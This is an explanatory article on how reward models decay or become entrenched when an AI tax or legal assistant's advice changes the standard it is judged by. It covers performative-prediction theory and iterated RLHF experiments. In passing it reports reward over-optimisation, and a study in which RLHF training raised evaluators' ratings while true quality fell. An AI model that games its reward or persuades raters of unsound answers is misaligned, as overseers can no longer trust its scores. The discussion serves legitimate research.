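# Reward models in domains that change in response to the model's own outputs

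## Reward models and the standards they are trained to predict

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives numerical scores to an AI system's answers. Developers use the scores to train that system, called the policy, to produce high-scoring answers more often. The method became widely known through chat assistants, where the scores mostly reflect what people like in an answer. In law, tax and finance, however, if enough people act on the system's advice, they can change the prices, practices and rules that made the advice right.

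A hypothetical tax assistant advises self-employed people, who can legally deduct "the costs of a home workplace". Neither the courts nor the tax office has settled what that phrase covers, such as whether it includes a whole broadband bill or a battery that powers the entire house. Last year the developer asked tax advisers to compare answers to questions like these, and most advisers preferred the answers that recommended claiming. A reward model trained on those ratings now scores such advice highly, so the assistant gives it and many people claim. The tax office may come to accept the practice, or it may challenge the claims and have the rule amended.

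The standard is whatever makes an answer right on a given date, such as the law in force, a market outcome or the judgement of qualified people. When it changes, ratings collected the year before may no longer match it.

### From ratings to scores

The usual training data are pairs. A rater reads one question and two answers and picks the better answer, and each recorded choice is a label. The reward model then learns scores that would make those choices likely, using a formula for paired contests that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of answers A and B, then

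P(raters prefer A to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. If response A advises claiming the broadband bill and scores 2.0, and response B advises against it and scores 0.5, the gap is 1.5. The formula then gives 1 / (1 + e^−1.5), or about 0.82, so the reward model predicts that about 82 raters in 100 would choose A. Scores of 10.0 and 8.5 would give the same prediction.

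*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard way to build a reward model. Developers take a language model, add a small layer that outputs one number, and train the whole model to reduce the loss −log P(the rater's actual choice). If the model gives response A about an 82% chance of being preferred to response B, a rater who picks A adds a loss of 0.20 and a rater who picks B adds 1.70. A new label that contradicts the old ones therefore has a large effect on the scores, but only after someone has collected it.

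Legal reward models of this kind already exist. In *LexReward*, Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) scored answers to Chinese legal questions on their style, legal content (such as the statutes cited) and chain of reasoning. They turned the scores into pairs, trained reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss, and used these to train policies, which improved on all three criteria. Each training example contains a question, a better answer and a worse one, but no date. If a statute changes, nothing in the example indicates that the preference was based on the old version.

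The next step is to train the policy. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes high-scoring answers more probable. As Lambert explains, developers usually add a penalty for straying from the policy's starting point, so that the policy maximises

average score − β × KL(policy, starting policy)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved and β sets the price of moving. For two possible answers, the best solution multiplies the starting odds of A over B by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β). Say the untrained assistant recommended claiming half the time, and β is 0.5. The odds become e^3, or about 20 to 1, and the trained assistant recommends claiming 95% of the time. Nearly one rater in five disagreed with that advice, yet only one user in twenty now hears the other view. This is partly why an assistant can move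 behaviour in a way that a divided profession does not.

An outcome reward model learns from results instead of preferences. Each answer has a label of correct or incorrect, with no second answer for comparison, and the model estimates the probability of success. For advice about a tax deduction, the result might be whether the claim survived an audit. An audit decision is in one way more reliable than an opinion, because it is a fact about how the tax office acted. But the decision may arrive years after the advice, and it exists only for the returns that the office examined. The office may have examined those returns because so many people made the same claim.

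Developers can also prompt a language model to do the grading, and this grader counts as a reward model when its scores train a policy. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) had a language model write a checklist of 7 to 20 items for each medical or scientific question, based on a reference answer, and used the checklist scores directly as the reward. A developer can update such a grader by pasting the amended tax rule into the prompt instead of paying for new ratings.

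A grader given a new rule may not apply it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the reference answers in question sets with different ones and told language models to grade against the reference they were given. On science questions with randomly swapped references, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% because it tended to grade by what it had learned in training. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

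Newer models can rely too heavily on the reference record they are given. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked four of them to spot answers that cited a superseded internet technical standard. Given a correct record of which standards had been replaced, the models caught nearly every such citation. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record. On the 24 affected answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 when it had only the dates and summaries of the cited standard and its replacement, but 1 when it also had the incomplete record. GPT-5.5's count fell from 23 to 9. A grader for tax advice would probably be no more current than its register of amendments, and such registers lag behind changes in the law.

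### Four things that can move

The training data shows three of the things that can change: the questions people ask, the answers being compared, and the raters' choices between them. The data doesn't include the standard itself, which the reward model learns only through raters' judgements or recorded outcomes. A reward model can therefore fit every label and still misjudge answers by that standard.

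The questions people ask change most easily. They change with each new tax year, whatever the assistant says. The assistant's advice also changes them. As word of the deduction spreads, people who had never heard of it ask how to claim it, and a few buy the battery so they can claim it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) describes the same effect in lending, where customers change their payment patterns because a model scores them.

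A policy's answers change during training, before any taxpayer has read one. A reward model typically learns from answers written by an early version of the policy, then has to score the different answers that the policy produces after further training. This can happen without any change in the law or in anyone's behaviour. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes over-optimisation, in which a policy's score rises while its answers get worse, to this mismatch.

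Raters' judgement changes as tax advisers read new cases, but the assistant can also change it in two ways. First, raters see its answers, and a persuasive answer may convince them whether or not it is sound. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes an experiment in which training on human feedback raised evaluators' opinion of a model's performance by 9.4 while a measure of its true quality fell by 1.8. Second, the assistant has changed the profession that raters work in. An adviser who sees the broadband claim on forty returns a season may stop regarding it as aggressive, even though no court or official has commented on it.

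Changing the standard itself takes the most steps, because taxpayers have to act on the advice and an institution then has to notice and respond. Both of the responses in the example have occurred in American tax history without AI. *IRS Endorses State and Local Tax Deduction Cap Workaround* (2020), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes how several states devised ways around a $10,000 cap on the deduction for state and local taxes. Two of these had opposite outcomes. Some states gave residents a tax credit for donations to a state fund, which turned a capped tax deduction into a charitable one. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax office, ended that by regulation. Accounting Today's *Tax Strategy Notice 2020-75 and the SALT Deduction Cap* reports that from 2019, taxpayers had to subtract the credit from the donation they deducted, unless the credit was 15% of the donation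 or less.

Other states taxed certain businesses directly and gave the owners a matching credit. Many practitioners had doubted that the IRS would allow this workaround, but in 2020 the Treasury announced that it would, according to *Treasury Announces That Pass through Entities Will Not be Subject to SALT* (2020), a note from another law firm, Ballard Spahr. The doubters had a decent argument that the tax worked economically as a tax on the owners. A reward model trained on their ratings in 2019 would have given lower scores to advice that turned out to be right.

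Acceptance can also be much quieter. Zelenak's *Custom and the Rule of Law* describes "customary deviations", in which the IRS departs from the tax code in the taxpayer's favour. The leading example is frequent flyer miles that employees earn on business trips and keep. In 2002 the IRS announced that the miles technically counted as income but that it did not intend to enforce the law. The standard here depends on the question, because "Is this income?" and "Will the IRS pursue me for it?" have different right answers. A rater who sees only "Do I need to report this?" could reasonably have either question in mind.

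A tax practice does not become acceptable just because many people adopt it. By September 2025 the IRS (2025) had imposed more than 32,000 penalties, worth over $162 million, in connection with false claims for tax credits that had spread on social media. The law on those claims was clear, whereas advice has the most influence where the law is unsettled, as with the home workplace. AI may also create more unsettled questions, because there is no official position on a strategy that nobody has tried. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, report that a language model produced a tax strategy that appears to be new.

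### Decay and entrenchment

Separating these movements requires four quantities, all defined for a single question. The reward model's verdict is m, here the 0.82 from the formula. The standard is s(0) when the raters gave their labels and s(t) at a later date t. While the law is unsettled, the natural measure of the standard is the share of all qualified advisers who would recommend claiming, given the law on that date. The advice-free baseline, b(t), is what the standard would have been at date t had the assistant never given its advice. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use the same kind of baseline for people's preferences. They consider how a person's preferences would have evolved if the AI system had done nothing, and count any departure from that path as influence.

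Outside drift is b(t) − s(0), the change in the standard that would have happened without deployment. Performative shift is the change that deployment causes, either in the standard, where it equals s(t) − b(t), or in the data, such as a rush of battery questions. It can move outcomes toward a prediction or away from it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) contrasts video recommendations, which can be self-fulfilling because people watch what a platform shows them, with traffic forecasts, which can be self-defeating because drivers crowd onto the road predicted to be clear.

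A reward model decays when its error against the current standard grows as its labels age, so that |m − s(t)| exceeds |m − s(0)|. Outside drift can cause decay, and so can a performative shift away from the model's verdict. Entrenchment requires that people following the advice have brought the standard closer to the verdict than the baseline would have been, so that |m − s(t)| is smaller than |m − b(t)|, and that the measured error has stayed no higher than at the start. If advice only slows a drift away from the verdict, the case counts as decay because the error still grows.

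Two years later, in both versions of the deduction, courts have been ruling against taxpayers on similar phrases. Without the assistant, professional support for claiming would have dropped from 0.75 to 0.50. But the assistant has been in use. Broadband claims are small and number in the millions, so the tax office decides that policing them costs more than it would recover and publishes guidance accepting them. Battery claims are large, so the office challenges them, and the legislature amends the rule to exclude batteries.

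| | Broadband bill | Home battery |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's verdict, m | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Standard at labelling, s(0) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Advice-free baseline, b(t) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Standard two years on, s(t) | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| Outside drift | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Performative shift | +0.35 | −0.50 |
| Error at labelling | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Error two years on | 0.03 | 0.82 |

The figures are invented, but the pattern requires no unusual conditions. The same reward model, with one set of labels and the same verdict on both questions, has become entrenched on broadband and has decayed on batteries. An average can hide both changes. If 95% of users ask about broadband and 5% about batteries, the mean error after two years is 0.95 × 0.03 + 0.05 × 0.82 ≈ 0.07, the same as at the start.

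Fresh ratings would fix only half of this. Advisers who rated the battery answers again would immediately reverse their preference, and retraining would update the model to match. But advisers who rated the broadband answers again would consult the new guidance and confirm the old score, even though the guidance exists because people took the advice. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that once a system has locked a person into a preference, retraining may only record the person's wish to keep it. That outcome isn't bad by definition, and taxpayers with small broadband bills may welcome it, though the treasury presumably welcomes it less. But the low error on broadband isn't evidence that the raters read the law correctly two years earlier, because without the assistant the same verdict would now be off by 0.32.

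## Performative stability and why a stable model need not be a good one

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that reliable economic forecasting was impossible, because an authoritative forecast would change people's behavior and so make itself wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the first mathematical reply to 1954, when Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true. If a forecast and the outcome that depends on it both lie between 0 and 1, a forecast of 0 cannot be above its outcome and a forecast of 1 cannot be below it. So if the outcome changes without sudden jumps as the forecast changes, at least one forecast must equal the outcome it causes.

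Such a forecast may be hard to find, and it may match an outcome that nobody wants. Both problems also arise when the forecaster is a machine-learning model that its developer keeps retraining. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), the original paper on the subject, develops the theory for that case.

### Stable and optimal models

Ordinary machine learning assumes one fixed source of data. Perdomo and colleagues replaced it with a distribution map, D(θ). For each setting θ of the model's parameters, D(θ) is the distribution of data that people produce once that model is in use. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on a single data point z, its performative risk is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

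PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. Stability is a different property. A model θ* is performatively stable if it is the best fit to its own data, meaning that θ = θ* gives the lowest possible

average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ*)

In this comparison, the data stay fixed while the candidate models vary. Repeated retraining fits each new model to the data produced under the previous model, so θ(k+1) is the best fit to D(θ(k)). If the developer deploys a stable model, retraining returns the same model.

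A simplified version of the tax deduction shows how this plays out. The figures are purely illustrative. A model predicts the probability θ that the tax office will accept a claim, and taxpayers see the prediction. The true probability then becomes

p(θ) = 0.30 + aθ

with 0 and 1 as its limits. The 0.30 is the acceptance rate without any influence from the model, and a is the strength of the response. If a is positive, a confident prediction encourages so many claims that the office gives way. If a is negative, the extra claims provoke a crackdown. The loss is the squared error (y − θ)², where y is 1 for an accepted claim and 0 for a rejected one. The best fit under this loss is the average outcome, so each round of retraining sets the prediction to the latest acceptance rate.

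With a = 0.5, the developer first predicts an acceptance rate of 0.30, which was correct before deployment. The prediction raises the rate to 0.45. Retraining the model to predict 0.45 raises the rate to 0.525, and the next round raises it to 0.5625. Each round halves the gap to 0.60, where the prediction and the outcome agree.

With a = −0.5, the predictions go from 0.30 to 0.15, 0.225 and 0.1875, overshooting by less each time as they approach 0.20.

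With a = −1.2, a prediction of 0.30 provokes such a strong crackdown that the office rejects every claim. The developer retrains on those rejections, and the prediction drops to 0. Few people now claim, so the office relaxes and the acceptance rate returns to 0.30, which becomes the next prediction, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. There is a stable prediction at about 0.136, but retraining moves away from it. If the first prediction is 0.140, the next two are 0.132 and 0.142, each 1.2 times as far from the stable prediction as the one before.

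### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges under three conditions:

- **Strong convexity (γ).** As the parameters move away from their best value, the loss curves upward at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature γ. This makes the best fit sharply defined, so a small change in the data cannot move it far.
- **Joint smoothness (β).** The slope of the loss changes by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters, and by at most β for each unit of change in the data point.
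- **Sensitivity (ε).** When the parameters change by one unit, the data distribution moves by at most ε. The yardstick is the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other.

If ε is below γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and repeated retraining approaches it from any starting point. After k rounds,

distance to the stable model ≤ (εβ/γ)^k × starting distance

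The proof starts with two deployed models a distance d apart. Their data differ by at most εd, so the slopes of their average losses differ by at most βεd. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, the best fits to the two sets of data are at most βεd/γ apart. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the gap by at most εβ/γ, and if this factor is less than 1, repeated retraining shrinks the gap toward zero.

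In the deduction model, ε is the absolute value of a, because changing the prediction by 0.1 changes the acceptance rate by 0.1 × a. Squared error has β = γ, so the limit on ε is 1. That is why the predictions converged when a was 0.5 or −0.5 but not when it was −1.2.

Convergence can still be slow. The prediction gets within 0.01 of the stable point in five rounds when a = 0.5, but takes 26 rounds when a = −0.9. If acceptance figures arrive once a tax year, that is 26 years, and the law would probably have changed by then for unrelated reasons. Perdomo and colleagues exclude such outside changes by assuming that the same model would produce the same data whenever the developer deployed it.

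The limit on ε is also a worst-case figure, so retraining may still converge above it, though this isn't guaranteed. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank's credit-scoring model with data on 18,357 people, who could adjust three of their ten financial features to look safer. Retraining converged in a few rounds when people adjusted little and failed to converge when they adjusted a lot. A version that updated the model by one small step per round converged at low sensitivities, even though every sensitivity they tested was above the theoretical limit for that method.

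### What goes wrong without the conditions

Perdomo and colleagues constructed a counterexample for each condition. Two of them work at any sensitivity above zero, however weak the feedback.

The first example drops strong convexity. The parameter θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome y equals εθ, and the loss is a constant times yθ. This loss is a straight line in θ, so its lowest point is at one end of the range. If y is slightly positive, the best fit is −1, which makes the next outcome negative, and then the best fit is 1. Retraining jumps between the two ends forever. The only stable point is 0, and retraining never reaches it unless it starts there. In ordinary machine learning, a lack of strong convexity usually just slows training.

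The second counterexample keeps strong convexity but has a kink in the loss, where the slope changes abruptly. A tiny change in the data can then move the best fit a long way, and retraining again alternates between two values.

The third example keeps both properties of the loss but raises the sensitivity. The loss is squared error and the outcome is 1 + εθ, which has no upper limit. At ε = 1 no stable point exists, because no number equals itself plus one. Above 1, a stable point exists, but retraining from any other starting point diverges. Probabilities cannot diverge, because they stay between 0 and 1. In the deduction model with a = 1.2, the predictions go from 0.30 to 0.66 to 1. The model is then stable and has no error, because the tax office now accepts every claim.

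Jumps in the response can remove the stable point. If the tax office rejects every claim when the prediction is at least 0.5 and accepts every claim otherwise, no prediction matches its own outcome, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1. Such jumps are common where people act on a cut-off. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a threshold. Among public school students in Wisconsin, the actual chance of graduating jumps at that threshold. A tax office that opens an investigation after a set number of claims would probably create a similar jump.

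### Loosening the conditions

Strong convexity rules out neural networks, and so any reward model built on a language model. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, got around this by measuring change in the model's predictions instead of its parameters. This is also more realistic, since people respond to predictions and never see the parameters. The squared error of a neural network is not convex in its parameters, but it is strongly convex in its predictions. In this version, retraining converges if

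√(Cε) × M / γ < 1

where M is the steepest slope of the loss and C limits how much rarer any kind of case can become once a model is in use. That result assumes that a blend of any two available models is also an available model. A real network of fixed size doesn't meet this assumption, so for networks the researchers proved something weaker. If the left-hand side is below one half, retraining gets close to a stable model, and how close depends on how well the network can approximate the ideal predictor.

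This result requires a stricter measure of how far the data move, the χ² divergence, which becomes infinite if a new model leads to cases that had no chance of occurring under another model. If nobody would claim for a home battery until an assistant suggested it, the result doesn't apply. Mofakhami and colleagues showed that the earth mover's distance is not enough, because retraining can then alternate between two models forever at any sensitivity. In a credit-scoring simulation, a small network settled down at the settings where the theory predicted it would. The researchers think it learned to rely less on the features that applicants could manipulate, which would be a point in favour of retraining.

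A developer can also keep old data when retraining. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that the rate (εβ/γ)^k is the best possible guarantee for a developer who retrains only on the latest data. It also shows that, in a modified form of the neural-network framework, averaging the two latest datasets raises the limit on sensitivity (measured by √ε × M/γ) from 1 to about 1.155.

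In the deduction model, averaging can help because older data damp swings in the predictions. With a = −1.2, retraining on only the latest outcomes made the predictions cycle between 0.30 and 0. If the developer instead averages the two latest batches once there are two, the predictions go 0.30, 0, 0.15, 0.21, 0.08, 0.12 and eventually reach 0.136. Averaging all past outcomes gives 0.30, 0, 0.15, 0.14, 0.138. With a = 0.5 the predictions don't swing, so old data only slow their climb to 0.60.

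Khorsandi and colleagues proved that in the original framework no weighting of past datasets can guarantee a rate better than (εβ/2γ)^k. If ordinary retraining halves the gap each round, the best that any mixture of old data could guarantee is to cut it to a quarter. In their credit-scoring experiment, adding a second dataset nearly halved the change in loss after each deployment in the early rounds, and further datasets helped less and less. The stable models are the same whichever datasets the developer mixes, so old data can make convergence smoother but can't produce a better stable model. In law or tax, an old dataset may also reflect a rule that no longer exists.

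Farina and Perdomo removed all conditions on how people respond by letting the developer choose among several models at random. They report, citing work by Anagnostides and others, that finding a single stable model above the limit on sensitivity can be "PPAD-hard", which means at least as hard as a large family of equilibrium problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. To avoid this difficulty, the developer runs a "no-regret" training algorithm, such as gradient descent, saves the model from each round, and deploys one of them at random. A no-regret algorithm's average loss over many rounds comes to be no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. Farina and Perdomo proved that the random mixture is approximately stable however people respond, and that the approximation improves with the number of rounds.

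For the tax office that reverses its decision at 0.5, a stable mixture would switch between a prediction of 0.5 and one just below it. Half of the resulting claims succeed. No single prediction does better on the combined record, so the mixture is stable. But its average loss is 0.25, the same as always predicting 0.5. The mixture also gives different predictions for the same claim at different times, which a tax adviser might struggle to explain to a client.

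### Several models at once

The results so far concern a single developer. In markets, many models predict the same outcome, and their users jointly affect it. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) gives the example of hedge funds whose trades shift the prices they are all forecasting. It studies a simplified version in which each model moves the outcome in the opposite direction to its prediction, in proportion to that prediction. The effect is stronger if, for instance, the fund has more capital. Each fund adjusts its model gradually after every round.

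If the adjustments are small enough relative to the models' total influence, the models converge to a point that is both stable and optimal. But for any fixed size of adjustment, enough total influence can produce mathematical chaos. Two starting points can lead to paths that repeatedly almost meet and then separate, so small initial differences make later predictions useless. Adding more models can cause this, even if each one makes only small adjustments.

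In a version of the deduction model with three tax assistants, each has a response strength of −0.4, so the acceptance rate is 0.30 − 0.4 × (θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃). Any one alone would converge to about 0.21. When all three start at 0.30 and retrain together, they behave like a single model with a = −1.2 and cycle between 0.30 and 0. A developer who measured only its own assistant's effect could miss this danger, because it would find a sensitivity of 0.4, well below the limit of 1. Farina and Perdomo's result on random mixtures extends to several developers, but each would have to use a suitable algorithm.

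### Lower error from a worse forecast

Even when retraining converges, a different model may have a lower performative risk. In the deduction model with a = 0.5, the risk of a prediction θ is

PR(θ) = p(1 − θ)² + (1 − p)θ² = p − 2pθ + θ²

and substituting p = 0.30 + 0.5θ gives

PR(θ) = 0.30 + 0.5θ − 0.6θ − θ² + θ² = 0.30 − 0.1θ

The risk falls steadily as the prediction rises. The stable prediction, 0.60, has a risk of 0.24, while the optimal prediction, 1, has a risk of 0.20. But the optimal prediction is a worse forecast because it presents acceptance as certain when the true rate is 0.80, so one claimant in five expects an acceptance that doesn't come.

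Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, explain this by splitting the squared error into two parts:

PR(θ) = (θ − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first part measures how far the prediction is from the true probability. The second measures how unpredictable the outcome is, which is greatest when p is 0.5. A forecaster can normally reduce only the first part, but one whose predictions influence the outcome can also reduce the second by making the outcome more certain. The stable prediction scores 0 + 0.24, and the optimal one scores 0.04 + 0.16.

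The same thing happens when the feedback is negative, though the optimal prediction then makes acceptance rarer:

| | a = 0.5 | a = −0.5 | a = −1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from 0.30 | converges | converges | cycles |
| Stable prediction (equals the true rate) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.136 |
| Its risk | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.118 |
| Optimal prediction | 1.00 | 0.275 | 0.25 |
| True rate under the optimal prediction | 0.80 | 0.163 | 0.00 |
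| Its risk | 0.20 | 0.149 | 0.063 |

In the last column, the optimal model predicts that a quarter of taxpayers' claims will succeed. This prediction encourages taxpayers just enough to provoke a crackdown in which no claims succeed.

Perdomo and colleagues found a similar gap in a simpler setting, a biased coin whose bias grows with the bias a model predicts. Bias here means the probability of heads minus 50%. If the coin's bias without feedback is μ and the feedback has strength ε, the stable prediction of the bias is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.10 and ε = 0.25, the stable model predicts a 63% chance of heads, which is correct. The optimal model predicts 70%, but the coin lands heads 65% of the time.

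They also proved that the two kinds of model cannot be too far apart. If the loss changes by at most L for each unit of change in the data, then

distance between stable and optimal models ≤ 2Lε/γ

This bound is reassuring when feedback is weak. In the deduction model it equals the absolute value of a, so with a = 0.05 the two predictions are at most five percentage points apart. With a = 0.5 retraining still converges, but the bound is 0.5, half the range from 0 to 1, and the actual distance is 0.4.

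### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to reduce performative risk. Learning means fitting current conditions better. Steering means changing the conditions so that they are easier to predict. If φ is the model now in use and θ is a possible replacement, then

PR(θ) = risk of θ on current data + change in that risk when the data move from D(φ) to D(θ)

The first term is learning and the second is steering. If a developer at the stable prediction of 0.60 considers predicting 1 instead, the first term is 0.40, because 40% of current claims fail. That looks far worse than the current 0.24, so any normal test on existing data would reject the change. The second term is −0.20, but it appears only after deployment.

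For the same reason, a developer can check stability with one dataset but can't easily confirm optimality. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data that a stable model produces never contradict it. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that confirming a model is optimal means comparing it with every other model on the data that each would produce. If the developer knows the sensitivity, current data can narrow the search. With ε = 0.5, moving the prediction from 0.60 to 1 can change the outcome rate by at most 0.20, so the new model's risk is between 0.20 and 0.60. That range includes values below the stable model's risk of 0.24, so the developer can't rule out the new model without trying it, which would mean telling real taxpayers that their claims are certain to succeed.

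Searching by small steps may not find the best model either. Perdomo and colleagues showed that the curve of performative risk can bend downward even when every condition for convergence holds. In the deduction model, the curve does this once a exceeds 0.5. The lowest risk is then at one end of the scale, and a developer who improves the model step by step can end up at the other.

Tsoy and colleagues studied what happens when a developer minimises performative risk over an unlimited series of deployments. In their model, each outcome rate is a weighted average of the latest prediction and the rate that would have occurred without it. They found that the forecasts stay permanently biased. In one case covered by their formulas, the long-run success rate is 70%, the prediction has a weight of 0.15, conditions change slowly, and the developer counts each period's error half as much as the previous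 one's. The developer ends up forecasting 85%, and the true rate rises to 77%. With plain retraining, the forecast and the true rate both end at 70%. Under negative feedback, plain retraining still ends up unbiased, but it moves the true rate further than minimising performative risk does.

That result seems to conflict with the deduction model, where plain retraining doubled the acceptance rate from 0.30 to 0.60. The difference is in the baseline, the acceptance rate without advice. The formula 0.30 + 0.5θ is also the average of θ and 0.60. On that reading, 60% of claims would have succeeded without advice, the first prediction of 0.30 lowered the rate, and retraining only let it recover. Both readings fit every outcome the developer could collect while the model is in use.

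### What the risk leaves out

Neither stability nor optimality depends on whether the resulting world is good. Performative risk measures only the mismatch between predictions and outcomes, so it leaves out whether the deduction is lawful, what it costs the treasury and who pays for an audit.

A small change to the deduction model shows this. If the acceptance rate is 0.20 + 0.5θ instead of 0.30 + 0.5θ, the risk becomes 0.20 + 0.1θ, and the optimal prediction switches from 1 to 0. The claim has the same merits, but the tax office starts out slightly more inclined to reject it, so rejection is the easier outcome to make predictable.

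*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, describes research on models that learn from people's judgements while also influencing them. The people and the model can reach a stable point, where neither changes any further. Some of these stable points are worse than others that the same people and model could have reached.

A biased forecast is not always harmful, either. Tsoy and colleagues give the example of a company that predicts how well its own drug works. An exaggerated prediction makes the drug somewhat more effective through the placebo effect. Patients benefit from the higher success rate, but the exaggeration also makes it harder for them to find out which drug on the market is best. Someone has to weigh these two effects, and a lower performative risk does not show which matters more.

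## Whether the stability theorems hold for reward models

The stability theorems describe a model whose predictions people see and react to. People in a reward model's domain never see its scores, only the answers of the policy trained on those scores. The reward model therefore first changes the policy's answers, which it will later have to score.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) treated iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a case of performative prediction in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, raters compare answers from the latest policy, and the developer then retrains the reward model and the policy.

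In the theorems, θ now stands for the reward model's parameters, and D(θ) is the distribution of labelled answers from a policy trained on that reward model. The reward model is performatively stable if retraining it on D(θ) produces the same reward model.

Wolf and colleagues add that a stable reward model would not be over-optimised, because it would still be the best fit to the answers of a policy trained against it. But the best fit can be poor if the reward model is too small to capture what raters care about.

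### Small changes in scores, large changes in answers

The convergence theorem needs a limit on sensitivity. Wolf and colleagues argue that iterated RLHF generally has no such limit, because a slightly different reward model can produce a very different policy.

If a policy maximises its score and nothing else, a small change in the reward model can change its behaviour abruptly. Suppose a reward model gives the same score to advising for and against a battery claim. If a new label raises one score by 0.001, the best policy gives that advice every time. *The Policy Cliff* proves more generally that when several answers tie for the best score, an arbitrarily small change in the scores can make the optimal policy jump. A policy that had spread its answers evenly over ten tied options would then move 90% of its probability to a single option.

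Developers usually add a penalty for departing from the starting policy, though, and this restores a limit. With two possible answers, as before, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of answer A by exp(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty and the gap is the difference in scores. If p is the resulting probability of A, then

change in p per unit of change in the gap = p(1 − p)/β ≤ 1/(4β)

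because p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4. With β = 0.5, changing the gap by 0.1 moves the policy's advice by at most five percentage points.

*The Policy Cliff* proves a similar limit for an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for varying its answers. The penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus plus a fixed bonus for answers that the starting policy favoured. The fixed bonus doesn't change when the scores change, so the limit should also hold for the penalty with any number of answers. This is an inference, since the paper's proof covers the entropy bonus. The paper describes the penalty as a way to preserve the starting policy's knowledge and to break ties.

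The limit is useful only if the penalty is strong. Wolf and colleagues set β to 0.0001, which allows p to change by up to 2,500 per unit of gap. If the policy gave A a 50% probability before training, moving the gap from −0.0005 to 0.0005 would raise the optimal probability of A from 0.7% to 99.3%. Real training stops before it reaches the optimum, so the actual change would probably be smaller. A developer could guarantee small changes by choosing a large enough β, but the policy would then learn less from the reward model.

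The theorem does not cover neural networks even when sensitivity is limited, because it also requires strong convexity. The Bradley-Terry loss needs an added penalty on large parameters to meet this condition, even for a linear reward model.

Retraining can still converge without these conditions, and there is reason to expect it to when only the policy's answers change. If raters' judgements stay fixed and the reward model is flexible enough to reproduce them, the best-fitting reward model stays the same even when the answers change a lot, as long as the labels cover all the relevant answers.

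This is almost the reverse of the deduction model, in which the claim stayed the same and its chance of acceptance changed. A tax assistant would face both kinds of change. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) notes that the standard framework allows both, and that researchers call the version with only the second kind "outcome performativity".

### Four rounds with an unchanging rater

Wolf and colleagues tested the case where only the answers change. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. Instead of human raters, they used a fixed 7-billion-parameter reward model to supply the labels, and they also treated its scores as the measure of true quality.

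In each of four rounds, this rater compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the researchers then trained a reward model and ran 6,000 steps of policy training. They repeated each configuration with eight random seeds, except for one that had four. They varied three design choices:

| Design choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which labels to train on | The latest batch, all batches pooled, or a fixed-size sample from all batches | Pooling worked best |
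| Which reward model to use | The latest, the average or minimum score of all so far, or one model with averaged parameters | Little difference at 70 million parameters; using the average or minimum score helped more at 160 million |
| Where the policy starts each round | The original policy, the previous round's policy, or a blend | The original policy was the most reliable |

Retraining helped. In the first round, the rater's scores collapsed once the policy had moved far from its starting point, becoming negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original policy kept positive scores even at that distance, whichever labels the researchers used. The gains flattened after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. In every round, the reward model's scores diverged from the rater's again as the policy moved away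 from the answers in the training data.

Most of the benefit of pooling seems to come from having more labels rather than from including older ones. By the fourth round, the pooled dataset was four times as large as the latest batch. A sample from all four rounds that was the same size as one batch did only slightly better than the latest batch alone.

Over-optimised policies were hard to recover. When each round continued from the previous policy, the average score from the rater never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. By then the policy's answers had become less varied, so further training had less variety to learn from. Blending the previous policy with its own starting point gave steady improvement on average, but did not recover the worst runs. Restarting from the original policy avoids the problem. A developer can restart a tax assistant in the same way, but the returns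 people have already filed on its advice will still be in place.

The study's main limitation is that the rater never changed. The experiment covers a shift in the answers but not in the standard, which in law can change between rounds.

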